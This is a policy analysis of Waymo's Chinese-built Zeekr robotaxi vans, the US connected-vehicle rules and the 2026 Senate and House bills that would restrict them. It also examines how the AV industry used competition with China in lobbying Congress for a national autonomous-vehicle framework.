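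Zeekr makes the van's body, battery and cabin. The van has a low, flat floor, wide sliding doors, Braille labels and three screens for passengers in the back. The Chinese technology outlet 快科技 reported in *美国人可以坐上中国电动车了* (2026) that the Chinese connectivity hardware and sensors are removed before the van reaches the United States. AI News (2026) likewise described "bare-bones" vehicles that travel from China to Waymo's plant in Arizona, where workers add the driving system.

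Waymo runs that plant, in Mesa, with the car-parts company Magna. *Scaling our fleet through U.S. manufacturing* (Waymo, 2025) announced the plant and presented it as an investment in American manufacturing. Workers there fit each Ojai with 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, 42% fewer sensors than the previous generation had. Peña told the senators that Waymo's cars had about 29 cameras at the time of the hearing. The new hardware costs less than $20,000 per vehicle.

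The tariff on Chinese electric cars is about 127.5%, so Waymo pays the US government more for each van than it pays Zeekr. Even so, the Ojai is cheaper than the Jaguar it replaces. Carscoops put the cost of each finished robotaxi at more than $100,000. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, put it at $98,000 to $115,000, compared with an estimated $200,000 for each Jaguar.

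These figures support Peña's claim about supply. Waymo needed a new vehicle because Jaguar stopped making the I-Pace in 2024 and delivered the last of Waymo's order in 2025, according to Gizmodo. At half the price per robotaxi, Waymo can put twice as many on the road for the same money. The figures also show how strong Chinese carmakers are. Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide can buy vehicles from the same industry without paying the American tariff, which gives them a cost advantage over Waymo that no AV law would remove.

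### Whether the reply answers the objection

By the text of the rule, Peña was probably right that Waymo complies. The rule defines a connected vehicle as one that combines networked hardware and software to communicate by radio. A van that arrives with no way to communicate is not a connected vehicle when Zeekr sells it, and becomes one only in Arizona, where an American company installs American software. Removing the connectivity serves the rule's main purpose, which was to stop China from collecting data from American cars or controlling them remotely, though Moreno could fairly call this a way around the rule.

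"No smarts" is harder to accept literally, because an electric van needs electronics to manage its battery, and usually to run its brakes, steering and airbags. The code in those parts is mostly firmware, which the rule does not cover, so Waymo can comply while its vans still contain Chinese code. That code is much less dangerous if it cannot send or receive data, so the van's security depends on whether Zeekr or one of its suppliers could have left something in the van that can.

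Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, said in October that it was entirely possible that China had installed sensors in the vehicles that record data and send it to China. She said she would have to inspect the inside of a vehicle to know whether Waymo's assurances were true. Waymo rejected the concern, saying that it tests the security of its vehicles and does not give Zeekr passenger information, vehicle data, source code or anything its driving system collects, according to the Indian newspaper Punjabi Jagran (2026).

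Waymo's promise not to share data does not address Cummings's point, because a hidden device could send data without Waymo's cooperation. The security tests are more relevant. A secret transmitter would need power, an antenna and a network connection, and Waymo and Magna closely inspect the wiring of every van when they fit the driving system. They would have a good chance of finding such a device, though they might miss a small one inside a sealed component. Cummings did not offer evidence that such a device exists.

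An attacker could also try to reach the Chinese components through Waymo's own connection. Peña told Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, that Waymo protects the car's control systems from outside connections and that nobody can hack in and drive a car remotely. He said he was not aware of anyone having gained access to the fleet's data or controls. An outside expert would still want to test Waymo's description of its design.

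Fix asked who was checking Waymo's claims, and for the most part Waymo is checking them itself. An independent laboratory could take apart a few vans chosen at random and publish the results. That would settle much of the argument, and it would be cheap for a company that plans to buy thousands of the vans.

But even a perfect inspection would not satisfy Moreno or Peters, because they also objected to Waymo buying from Zeekr instead of an American carmaker. Peña answered that cheap, reliable vehicles help an American company stay ahead in autonomous driving. That answer is reasonable if the race is about driving systems, as Peña described it, but it is much less persuasive to a senator who also wants the United States to win in carmaking.

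His word "stable" is also doubtful, because Waymo's supply depends on relations between two governments, and either could stop it. The US government came closer to stopping it within three months of the hearing.

### The Connected Vehicle Security Act

Moreno and Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced their bill on 29 April 2026. As introduced, the U.S. Senate's *Connected Vehicle Security Act of 2026* (2026) would write much of the Commerce Department's rule into law and go well beyond it. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill, with amendments, in July.

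The April text seems almost tailored to Waymo's vans. From 1 January 2027 it would ban the import, manufacture and sale of any connected vehicle made or designed in China, even if someone had removed the banned software and hardware before import or was going to install replacements afterwards. The bill would also count a vehicle as connected if its maker designed it to communicate by radio, even if it can no longer do so when it arrives. Peña's reply to Moreno would therefore no longer be a defence.

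Moving production to another country would not avoid the ban either, because the bill would cover connected vehicles from any manufacturer in which Chinese companies hold more than 15% of the shares, votes or board seats. The limit is 25% for suppliers of software and hardware. The bill also covers vehicles that a company has renamed or altered to get around the ban, so the name Ojai would not exempt Waymo's vehicles.

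The bill would ban Chinese connectivity hardware from 2030, as the current rule does, but it defines that hardware more broadly, to include electronics that manage a battery, along with airbags and seat belts. Between 2030 and 2032, the Commerce Department would phase in the ban on items the current rule does not cover. Even if Waymo persuaded the government to let the vans in, it might still have to replace parts of the battery system.

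Waymo could ask the Commerce Department for an authorization. The department would have to consult four other departments and find "clear and convincing evidence" that the vans posed no undue risk of data theft or remote control. It would also have to find no risk to critical infrastructure, to the country's industrial base or to national security in any other way. It would then have to send Congress its written risk assessment and wait 60 days, during which Congress could pass a resolution to block the authorization.

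The industrial base test is probably the hardest for Waymo. A laboratory could show that a van has no hidden transmitter, but Waymo would also have to show that buying thousands of vehicles from a Chinese company does not harm American carmaking. Moreno and Peters had already made their views on that clear.

The timing would also be difficult, because the department would have until 1 January 2027, the day the ban would start, to set up an application procedure. With the 60-day wait, an authorization it approved that day could not take effect until March. Companies could also ask whether the ban applied to a particular product and get an answer within 45 days. Opinions the department issued under the existing rule before 2027 would generally stay in force, which could help Waymo if it had one about the Ojai.

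The bill probably wouldn't affect robotaxis already on the road at first, since its main ban covers making, importing and selling vehicles. But it would also require the Commerce Department to write regulations against specific transactions that threaten security, and it defines a transaction to include using a vehicle, repairing it or updating its software.

Vans waiting at the Arizona plant would be in a worse position. If fitting a driving system counts as manufacturing a connected vehicle, Waymo could no longer finish them after 1 January. Peña's statement to Blackburn that Waymo is not a vehicle manufacturer would then matter a great deal. The minimum penalty for each illegal transaction is $1.5 million or five times the transaction's value, whichever is higher. If the government treated each van as a separate transaction, the fine per van would be more than ten times the cost of the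 finished robotaxi.

Waymo could still import vans for testing, but not to carry the public. It could also run Zeekr vans in London or Tokyo, though it would probably have to install its driving system in them outside the United States.

### The exemption in the House bill

The House took a different approach in the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, a broad car safety bill. Section 301 of the 19 May version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7389* (2026), would stop any manufacturer under Chinese control from selling motor vehicles, connected or not, in the United States or importing them. A 15% stake would be enough to count as control. The ban would apply even if the manufacturer went through an "unaffiliated third party", an arrangement much like Waymo's with Zeekr.

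One of the exceptions in Section 301 could exempt the Ojai entirely. The ban would not apply to vehicles that a company imports under "a master services agreement or other similar contract" signed before 1 January 2026. Waymo and Zeekr announced their partnership in 2021, and Waymo had been importing the vans since 2024, so the companies must have had some kind of contract before that date.

The exception has no limit on the number of vehicles and no end date of its own. If the contract lets Waymo order more vans whenever it wants, the company could keep buying them for the five years that section 301 would be in force. The wording leaves some doubt about whether a contract to supply vans is "similar" to a services agreement, and about what would happen if the companies signed a new contract or changed the old one. A competitor that tried to copy Waymo's approach in 2027 could not use the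 exception.

Another exception covers Chinese-controlled companies that have made passenger cars in the United States for at least five years. It appears to fit Volvo, which belongs to Geely, as Zeekr does, and has a factory in South Carolina. Zeekr has no American factory, so Waymo would need the exception for old contracts.

The penalties are lighter than in the Senate bill and would apply to the manufacturer. Zeekr could have to pay up to $100,000 for each vehicle, roughly what a finished Ojai costs Waymo. The attorney general could also ask a court to stop the sales.

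The three sets of rules would treat Waymo's vans very differently:

| | Connected vehicle rule | Connected Vehicle Security Act (April text) | Section 301 (May text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Model year 2027 for software, 2030 for hardware | 1 January 2027 for vehicles and software, 2030 for hardware | When the bill becomes law, for five years |
| Chinese ownership | Control, with no fixed percentage | Over 15% of a vehicle maker; over 25% of a supplier | 15% or more |
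| Zeekr van without connectivity | Allowed | Banned | Banned, unless an exception applies |
| Waymo's best defence | American software and connectivity | An authorization from the Commerce Department | A contract signed before 2026 |
| Likely effect on supply | Imports continue | Imports stop in January 2027 without an authorization | Imports continue if the contract qualifies |

### Waymo's supply in 2027

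Waymo had brought about 3,200 Zeekr vehicles through the Port of Los Angeles by August 2026, according to Santana's *Waymo imported 3,200 Chinese-built Zeekr EVs through the Port of LA*. More than 2,600 arrived that year, and nearly 1,000 were at the Arizona plant in mid-August. Waymo may have been stockpiling vans before the law changed, or it may have been importing them faster than its workers could equip them.

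Axios' *Waymo's cheaper robotaxis collide with China crackdown* (2026) warned on 1 September that the vans could violate tighter restrictions. That day, Waymo opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, and its commercial fleet passed 4,000 vehicles, already more than the 3,500 robotaxis Pony.ai hoped to have by the end of the year.

The New York Post reported on 19 October that Waymo planned to have imported 5,100 Zeekr vehicles by the end of 2026, according to Herger. About 1,900 of them would therefore have to arrive between August and December. Waymo responded publicly much as Peña had in February, and added that its vehicles comply fully with the Commerce Department's rule.

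On the same day, Semafor reported that Waymo wanted 8,000 robotaxis by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027. Waymo had just borrowed $5 billion to expand in the United States and abroad, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports* (Collins, 2026).

Waymo could reach its 2026 target if the planned imports arrive on time. It had about 3,700 Jaguars in August, and 5,100 Zeekrs would bring the total to about 8,800 vehicles, though some would be in testing or waiting for equipment. The 2027 target would be harder to meet, because Waymo would need at least 11,200 more vehicles in a year while its oldest Jaguars wore out.

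If the Senate bill became law in its April form, almost all of those cars would have to come from another manufacturer. Waymo's other choice is the Hyundai Ioniq 5, but Herger said in October that people had seen very few of them with Waymo's equipment. Hyundai makes the Ioniq 5 in large numbers, including in Georgia, so the main difficulty would be adapting the driving system and fitting it to thousands of cars quickly. Waymo would probably miss its target by a wide margin, but the shortage would not be permanent. If its contract qualified under section 301, Waymo could keep buying from Zeekr while it prepared the Hyundai.

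The Senate bill was still a proposal on 22 October, ten weeks before its January start date. Punjabi Jagran reported that day that it would keep out every Chinese-made vehicle, even those with American software.

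## How the China argument was used in lobbying and what Congress did

Moreno and Slotkin treated competition with China as a reason to stop Waymo's imports. The self-driving industry had already been citing that competition to argue for a national autonomous vehicle law. But the industry wanted the law before it had any serious Chinese rivals.

### The argument before 2025

An earlier SELF DRIVE Act passed the House by unanimous consent in the 2017–2018 Congress, according to JD Supra (2026). It would have limited state rules on AV performance and eventually raised the exemption cap to 100,000 vehicles. A similar Senate bill passed the Commerce Committee in October 2017, but several Democrats, including Markey, thought its safety rules were too weak, and it never reached a full Senate vote. Supporters including Peters tried to attach it to must-pass legislation at the end of 2018 but failed.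 The industry tried the same tactic with the 2026 highway bill.

In 2017 supporters argued mainly that AVs would save lives and that conflicting state rules would hold them back. Nobody could yet have made Peña's argument about Chinese fleets, because Pony.ai had started at the end of 2016 and WeRide in 2017, and neither had a robotaxi service.

The industry's main requests, limits on state rules and relief from standards written for human drivers, date back to at least 2017, before the Chinese competition they are now supposed to address. This does not show that the requests are wrong, because a new reason can strengthen an old request.

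China had become part of the case for AV legislation by July 2023, when a House subcommittee held a hearing titled with a phrase ending in "Beating China" to discuss a draft bill. The trade group, which began in 2016 as the Self-Driving Coalition for Safer Streets, had become the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association in 2022.

### The trade group's paper and the coalition

The association published its policy paper, *Securing American Leadership in Autonomous Vehicles*, on 19 January 2025, the day before Donald Trump returned to the White House. Farrah later told the Senate that the paper's recommendations would speed up deployment and "solidify the U.S. as the global leader". However, the association wanted only to adapt the existing regulatory system to self-driving vehicles, not to create a new one.

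The association uses "American leadership" loosely. Its 33 members include Honda, Volkswagen's American arm and the Canadian truck developer Waabi. Another member, Volvo Cars, belongs to Geely, the Chinese group whose Zeekr brand builds Waymo's vans. Tesla, which sent its own witness to the Senate, is not a member.

In November 2025 the association helped form a broader coalition, United for Autonomy. Its members included carmakers, trucking companies, retailers, the US Chamber of Commerce and organisations for blind people and wheelchair users. The coalition and 24 other organisations wrote to Cruz and Cantwell on 3 February 2026, the day before the Senate hearing. United for Autonomy (2026) described China as America's closest competitor in AVs and "determined to replace the U.S." The coalition wanted Congress to use the surface transportation bill to pass a framework that would let American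 companies "compete and win".

The coalition also wrote that good federal policy would let American companies lead in developing "standards and practices worldwide". Peña made nearly the same claim the next day, but as a warning about what China would do if Congress failed. Waymo belongs to the trade group that helped set up the coalition, so Peña's warning looks like a stronger version of a message the industry had already agreed on.

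Many of the people who signed the letter had reasons unrelated to China. For example, a blind person in Washington would benefit from robotaxis there regardless of which company operates in Dubai. Two truck safety groups, the Institute for Safer Trucking and Road Safe America, also signed, which makes it harder to describe the coalition as companies seeking weaker rules. But the letter did not commit the signers to much. It listed safety, disability access, supply chains and cybersecurity as subjects for the law, but did not mention overriding state rules, the issue most likely to divide them.

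On 13 January, the House had held its own hearing, which covered 16 vehicle bills. The hearing's title included the phrase "Cement U.S. Automotive Leadership" (Cain, 2026, *Written Testimony of Hilary Cain*). Cain spoke for the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents nearly all the major carmakers and had joined United for Autonomy. So by the time Peña testified, the largest carmakers' group and the AV companies' association were already asking together for a national framework.

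### The choice Farrah gave the senators

Farrah told the Senate committee that leaving a "void at the federal level" would help China and keep the states in charge of regulation. The alternative, he said, was for the committee to lead on a federal framework that would make roads safer, improve access and supply chains, and settle questions about AV design and performance.

In his spoken remarks, he said America was "no longer alone in the quest to have self-driving vehicles". He described China as "bound and determined" to lead, according to WCBM's *Self-driving car industry ‘trying to overcome human error’*.

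The choice Farrah presented leaves out several options. NHTSA could write new rules under existing law, as it was beginning to do. Congress could give NHTSA more money and staff without restricting the states, which Smith preferred, or pass a much stricter law than the industry wanted. Any of these would fill at least part of the void, and Farrah did not explain why China would benefit from them.

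Farrah also treated state regulation as part of the problem, although he praised the states elsewhere in his testimony. Active state regulation does not obviously help Baidu, so he needed to show that leaving the states in charge slows American companies enough to affect how they compete abroad. His evidence about China did not address whether it does.

Most of that evidence concerned the size of the Chinese market. He cited a forecast that China's AV market would grow from about $17 billion in 2024 to $171 billion in 2033. He also cited a Goldman Sachs forecast that the Chinese robotaxi market would grow from $54 million in 2025 to $47 billion in 2035, with annual revenue per car rising from up to $9,000 to up to $31,000.

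These forecasts cover business inside China, where American robotaxi companies do not operate and have little prospect of doing so. They suggest that Chinese companies could one day earn enough at home to pay for expansion overseas. But Farrah attributed the expected growth to cheaper hardware and software and lower running costs, and an American law would not change any of these.

Farrah wrote that Pony.ai was providing more than 26,000 trips a week in China. By his figures, Waymo was providing about 15 times as many in six American metropolitan areas, without the federal framework he said American companies needed.

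### Tesla's warning about manufacturing

Moravy also told the senators that China would shape the technology and its standards if the United States did not lead. But he thought it "perhaps more important" that China would then be "the dominant manufacturer of transportation for the 21st Century".

This claim is about factories, and it fits Tesla better than Waymo. Tesla designs, builds and sells its own cars. Moravy told the committee that Tesla had more than 100,000 employees and that four of the five top-ranked American-made vehicles in 2025 were Teslas. Waymo buys its vehicles from other companies, including a Chinese one. If Congress acted on Moravy's warning, it might well stop Waymo's imports, as Moreno wanted.

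Moravy's warning also comes late. China already makes about three times as many motor vehicles as the United States, and it built that lead with ordinary cars. Robotaxis could widen the lead if they replaced many privately owned cars and Chinese factories built them. But rules about steering wheels and crash reports have little effect on battery or labour prices, which matter much more to where a company builds its cars. Moravy left Tesla's Shanghai factory, one of its largest, out of his account of the company's manufacturing.

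He asked Congress to let the Transportation Department create national standards for autonomous driving and to update rules that do not suit electric drivetrains, automated driving or over-the-air software updates. These changes would directly benefit Tesla and its Cybercab.

### What each speaker wanted because of China

People with quite different aims used the same rival to support them:

| Speaker | The danger from China | The request |
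|---|---|---|
| Peña, Waymo | Chinese companies set the world's standards | Safety case, data repository, freedom from manual controls, disability access |
| Farrah, AV trade group | China dominates the global AV market | 11 changes to federal law, including driverless trucks across state lines |
| United for Autonomy | China replaces the United States as leader | A framework covering safety, access, supply chains and cybersecurity |
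| Moravy, Tesla | China dominates vehicle manufacturing | National standards for autonomy and updated vehicle rules |
| Cruz | Innovation moves elsewhere | A national standard in the surface transportation bill |
| Dingell | China moves further ahead and exploits gaps in regulation | Strong oversight, a fully functioning NHTSA and help for domestic manufacturing |

None of Farrah's 11 requests deals with foreign markets or Chinese suppliers. One would require companies to plan for cyberattacks, which would be useful whoever the attacker was. Two have some connection with competition, because paid service during tests and a voluntary demonstration programme with uniform federal rules might help a young American company grow. His requests on disability access and warning lights for trucks have almost no connection with competition.

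Unlike the companies, Dingell used China to argue for a stronger regulator. The companies wanted a framework that would make it easier to put vehicles on the road, though it would also impose some duties on them.

### How opponents replied

Labour unions were the best organised opponents. Bloomberg Government reported in February that the industry group representing Waymo had pushed the SELF DRIVE Act "against union resistance". Unions already had considerable influence. Congress left heavy trucks out of the 2017 bills after the Teamsters, the truck drivers' union, campaigned against including them. California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 requiring a person in heavy driverless trucks, but the governor vetoed both.

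The unions' main objection is that driverless vehicles will put drivers out of work. Competition with China has little bearing on this objection, because a truck driver in Ohio who loses a job gains nothing when Waymo beats Baidu in Dubai. The objection does not refute the China argument either, since a technology can eliminate jobs and still be strategically important.

Farrah answered the unions on jobs without relying on China. He cited a study for the Transportation Department that found autonomous trucking would add as many as 35,000 jobs a year on average across the economy. Most of the study's scenarios involved no layoffs of existing truckers. This reply is more relevant to the unions' concern than the China argument, though new jobs elsewhere might not suit a laid-off driver.

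Safety groups focused on whether companies would have to prove their vehicles were safe. Brooks had objected in January that nobody in government would have to read a safety case before the cars went into service. Consumer Reports (2026) began its letter for the Senate hearing by citing its long record of promoting seat belts and anti-rollover systems. Wilson (2026), in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*, reports that other groups sent a joint letter in June about safety problems in the highway bill, which critics said would allow a rapid rollout of untested AVs.

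Insurers had asked Congress to keep safety and the states at the centre of AV regulation. Cruz questioned their motives in his opening remarks, transcribed in *Hearings to examine the future of self-driving cars* (2026). He said lower accident rates challenge "business models built on high premiums". But he also praised the insurer Lemonade for charging less when Tesla's driving software is on. Moravy said the discount was about 50% per mile and presented it as proof that the software was safe. If an insurer can win customers by charging less for safer cars, not all insurers have a reason to resist them. Insurers also have an ordinary reason to care about state authority, because the states regulate insurance.

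Local officials and their allies were most concerned about federal preemption of state rules. Competition from China is relevant to preemption only if state rules are what holds American companies back. Of the critics, Smith addressed this point most directly and saw no connection between the states' powers and America's credibility abroad.

Smith also questioned whether an American victory would be enough. In his written answers to senators after the hearing, *Professor Bryant Walker Smith's Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record*, he warned that automated driving could give "vast power over our everyday lives" to a few companies, or to governments whose favour those companies want. His warning applies to American companies as much as to Chinese ones, whereas the industry had assumed that the winner's nationality was what mattered.

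Most opponents therefore did not address the China argument, and the industry mostly used it without answering their objections. Dingell, who had helped write the bill, engaged with the China argument most effectively.

### The vote on the SELF DRIVE Act

The House subcommittee that deals with vehicle safety approved the bill by 12 votes to 11 on 10 February, six days after Peña's testimony. Smart Cities Dive reported that Dingell had withdrawn her sponsorship and voted no.

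China was not the reason for Dingell's opposition. In her prepared remarks for that meeting, *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery* (2026), she said that "every day we delay", China and other competitors pull further ahead in electric, autonomous and connected vehicles. She wanted Congress to give the industry certainty and complained that policy bounced "from administration to administration". Most of these points were consistent with Peña's argument.

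Peña warned that Chinese companies would fill the gap left by the lack of a national law, while Dingell warned that "without strong oversight", foreign competitors and other bad actors would exploit gaps in regulation and put safety and privacy at risk. On her view, a weak national law could still leave such gaps. She could therefore accept everything Peña said about Chinese progress and still vote against the bill he supported.

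Smart Cities Dive reported concerns about preemption and insufficient data. The concern about data had some basis in the text, because the version introduced five days earlier had weakened some of the reporting rules in the January draft. But Dingell told the meeting she believed Congress would eventually pass a national framework with support from both parties.

Her vote is the best evidence that the China argument had little effect on its own. She came from a car-making state, believed that China was gaining, wanted a national framework and had sponsored this one, so she was more likely than most to be won over by it. A compromise on safety or preemption might have kept her support, but a stronger warning about Baidu probably would not have.

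### What the committees passed in May

In May the full House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act by 48 votes to 1. The act was the committee's main vehicle safety contribution to the surface transportation bill, and an obvious place for a national AV framework. But it contained no major AV provisions, according to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026), an analysis by lawyers at Holland & Knight.

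That left Waymo without the national safety case, the data repository or the relief on manual controls that Peña had asked for. Leaving these out probably helped make the vote near-unanimous. Committee leaders told supporters of the SELF DRIVE Act that they would keep working to add it to the final highway package, but in June the parties still had not agreed.

Legislation on self-driving trucks fared better. On 22 May, the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee voted 62 to 2 to approve the BUILD America 250 Act, its five-year, $580 billion highway bill. It is the first surface transportation bill to include a federal framework for autonomous trucks, buses and other commercial vehicles that cross state lines.

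The Transportation Department would have two years to write a safety standard based on safety cases. A manufacturer would have to show that its vehicle performs at least as safely as one with a human driver. This is clearer than the SELF DRIVE Act's test of whether the system presents an "unreasonable risk". It could also be harder to meet, depending on which human drivers the department chose for the comparison.

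The bill would keep a human operator on board school buses and trucks carrying hazardous materials that require warning placards. A Level 3 truck would need a qualified person in the driver's seat, ready to take over. A Level 4 truck carrying other loads could in principle run with no one on board.

People who drive or supervise the trucks remotely would need the right licence and would have to be in the United States. Their monitoring time would count towards the legal limit on driving hours. The location requirement would address Markey's complaint about workers in the Philippines, but only for commercial vehicles. A committee including labour, industry, police and safety representatives would advise on matters such as how many trucks one person can safely supervise.

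The bill includes much of what Farrah had asked for on trucks. It would let sensors stick out beyond the normal width limit and allow warning lights mounted on the cab. When an ordinary truck breaks down, the driver gets out and puts warning devices on the road, which a truck with no one aboard cannot do. The trucking regulator had already given the developer Aurora a waiver for this in October 2025.

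Labour also gained a lot, including the rules on operators, grants to train and support drivers and mechanics, and a place on the advisory committee. These concessions explain the support from both parties better than the China argument does, because moving freight between American states does little to help an American robotaxi company win business abroad.

The bill also states that existing federal preemption of state commercial vehicle safety rules applies to autonomous vehicles. Members could accept this more easily than the limits in the SELF DRIVE Act because the federal government could already override state safety rules for trucks. States were still fighting over driverless trucks in August, when Chenoweth reported lawsuits and public opposition.

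### Whether China changed any votes

Several of these bills did contain provisions aimed at China, and those provisions attracted less opposition than the national AV framework:

| Measure | Committee vote | Self-driving rules | Measures against China |
|---|---|---|---|
| SELF DRIVE Act | 12–11 in a House subcommittee, February | A national framework | A review of the connected vehicle rule |
| Motor Vehicle Modernization Act | 48–1 in House Energy and Commerce, May | Nothing major | Section 301, banning sales by Chinese-controlled carmakers |
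| BUILD America 250 Act | 62–2 in House Transportation, May | A framework for commercial vehicles | No federal money for lidar from "countries of concern" |
| Connected Vehicle Security Act | Approved by Senate Commerce, July | None | A ban on Chinese connected vehicles and technology |

The lidar provision would stop the Transportation Department and anyone spending its grants from buying laser sensors from countries of concern, a label that American laws usually apply to China. Chinese suppliers could lose some public business. The provision would not affect foreign safety rules or help an American company sell rides.

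Members vote on whole bills, so the table cannot show that these provisions won any votes. A representative may have supported $580 billion for roads and transit without considering lidar. The Connected Vehicle Security Act deals only with Chinese vehicles, so concern about China explains the Senate committee's vote for it more clearly than it explains the other votes.

But that bill is based on the fear that Chinese vehicles could spy on Americans or put American factories out of business, not on Peña's claim that Chinese companies will write the world's standards if the United States has no AV law. The bill might even slow Waymo down by cutting off its supply of vans.

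No vote for a national AV framework can be traced to Peña's claim in the same way. China gave the main supporters in Congress another reason to press for a framework, but they already wanted one. Latta sponsored the 2017 SELF DRIVE Act in the House, and Peters helped lead the Senate bill, before Chinese robotaxis were on the road in any number.

Peña's argument may still have helped put the subject on the agenda. Cruz cited the race with China when he announced the hearing, and Land Line, a truckers' magazine, noted that it was a common theme there. Agreeing on a bill was harder. Members of both parties also wanted reassurance about labour and cybersecurity, according to the Eno Center for Transportation.

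### What the administration did without Congress

While the SELF DRIVE Act was stalled, NHTSA proposed changes from March to June 2026 that would remove conflicts between five safety standards and vehicles with no manual controls. If NHTSA adopts these changes, companies such as Tesla and Zoox will get part of what the industry wanted from Congress, though they may still need exemptions from other standards.

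Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that by July the administration was also working on safety requirements for how AVs behave on the road. These rules were meant to address mishaps on American streets and would begin to fill the largest gap in the federal standards. That month Congress was also considering a bill on robotaxis and emergency crews, another practical problem unrelated to which country leads in AVs.

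The Transportation Department still asked Congress to authorise a federal AV pilot programme and lift some restrictions on deploying driverless vehicles, according to Holland & Knight. These requests are similar to Farrah's, which were for a demonstration programme and relief from rules on manual controls. Only Congress can raise the exemption cap, and a statute could outlast NHTSA's new rules.

NHTSA's work weakens the claim that the US must either pass a new law or leave a void for Chinese companies to fill. In 2026 the US government was rewriting its own standards and had helped draft the UN regulation. Chinese companies could not take over those roles by putting more cars on the road in Abu Dhabi.

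### The highway bill misses its deadline

The industry had chosen the surface transportation bill because Congress would have to act on highway funding by 30 September, but Congress postponed the decision.

The Senate was late with its highway bill from the start. Several committees share responsibility for it, and in June the leaders of one gave this as a reason for the delay, according to Roll Call's *‘Time’s a-ticking’ on highway bill, senators acknowledge* (2026). The Senate Commerce Committee was reportedly preparing its own bill covering both trucks and passenger AVs. In July, Sam Graves, the Missouri Republican who chaired the House Transportation Committee, said the House would not vote on its highway bill until after the August break (Ogozalek, *Graves*, 2026).

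By late July both chambers were working on an extension. The Senate passed it on 8 August by 90 votes to 6, and the House on 1 September by 370 to 48. President Trump signed it the next day, so existing transport programmes could continue until 11 December, according to AASHTO Journal's *House Passes Senate CR to Extend Federal Gov't Funding* (2026). The extension let Congress avoid deciding whether to include an AV framework.

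This exposed a weakness in the industry's plan. A deadline forces Congress to keep funding roads and transit, but members can leave a dispute about self-driving cars unsettled whenever it threatens to delay that funding. The same thing had happened to the Senate's AV bill in 2018.

Graves still hoped to pass a full highway bill before the end of the year and called it "a top priority", according to Mass Transit's *Surface Transportation programs extended to December 2026* (2026). Democrats then won the House in the November elections. Wilson reported that Rick Larsen of Washington, the likely next chairman of the Transportation Committee, would not start again "from scratch". Larsen had introduced BUILD America 250 with Graves, according to NACo (2026), which represents county governments. The truck provisions therefore have a better chance of surviving into the new Congress than most unfinished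 legislation, although advocacy groups were petitioning Larsen to abandon the whole bill.

By early December the argument over transport was about money. The extension had left out a large part of the guaranteed funding that the 2021 law provided, and states and transport agencies faced a shortfall of about $36.8 billion a year. Wood (2026) reported in *Division J Coalition Urges Congress to Restore Guaranteed Transportation Funding* that senators and transport groups met on 2 December to demand that Congress restore the funding. The groups were already planning for another extension, with the full bill to follow. Markey attended and called for more money for trains.

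Ten months after Peña warned that Chinese companies would fill the gap, Congress had still not passed a national autonomous vehicle law. Bills that do not become law by 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then run the House committees, so Dingell's demand for strong oversight will carry more weight than it did in February.
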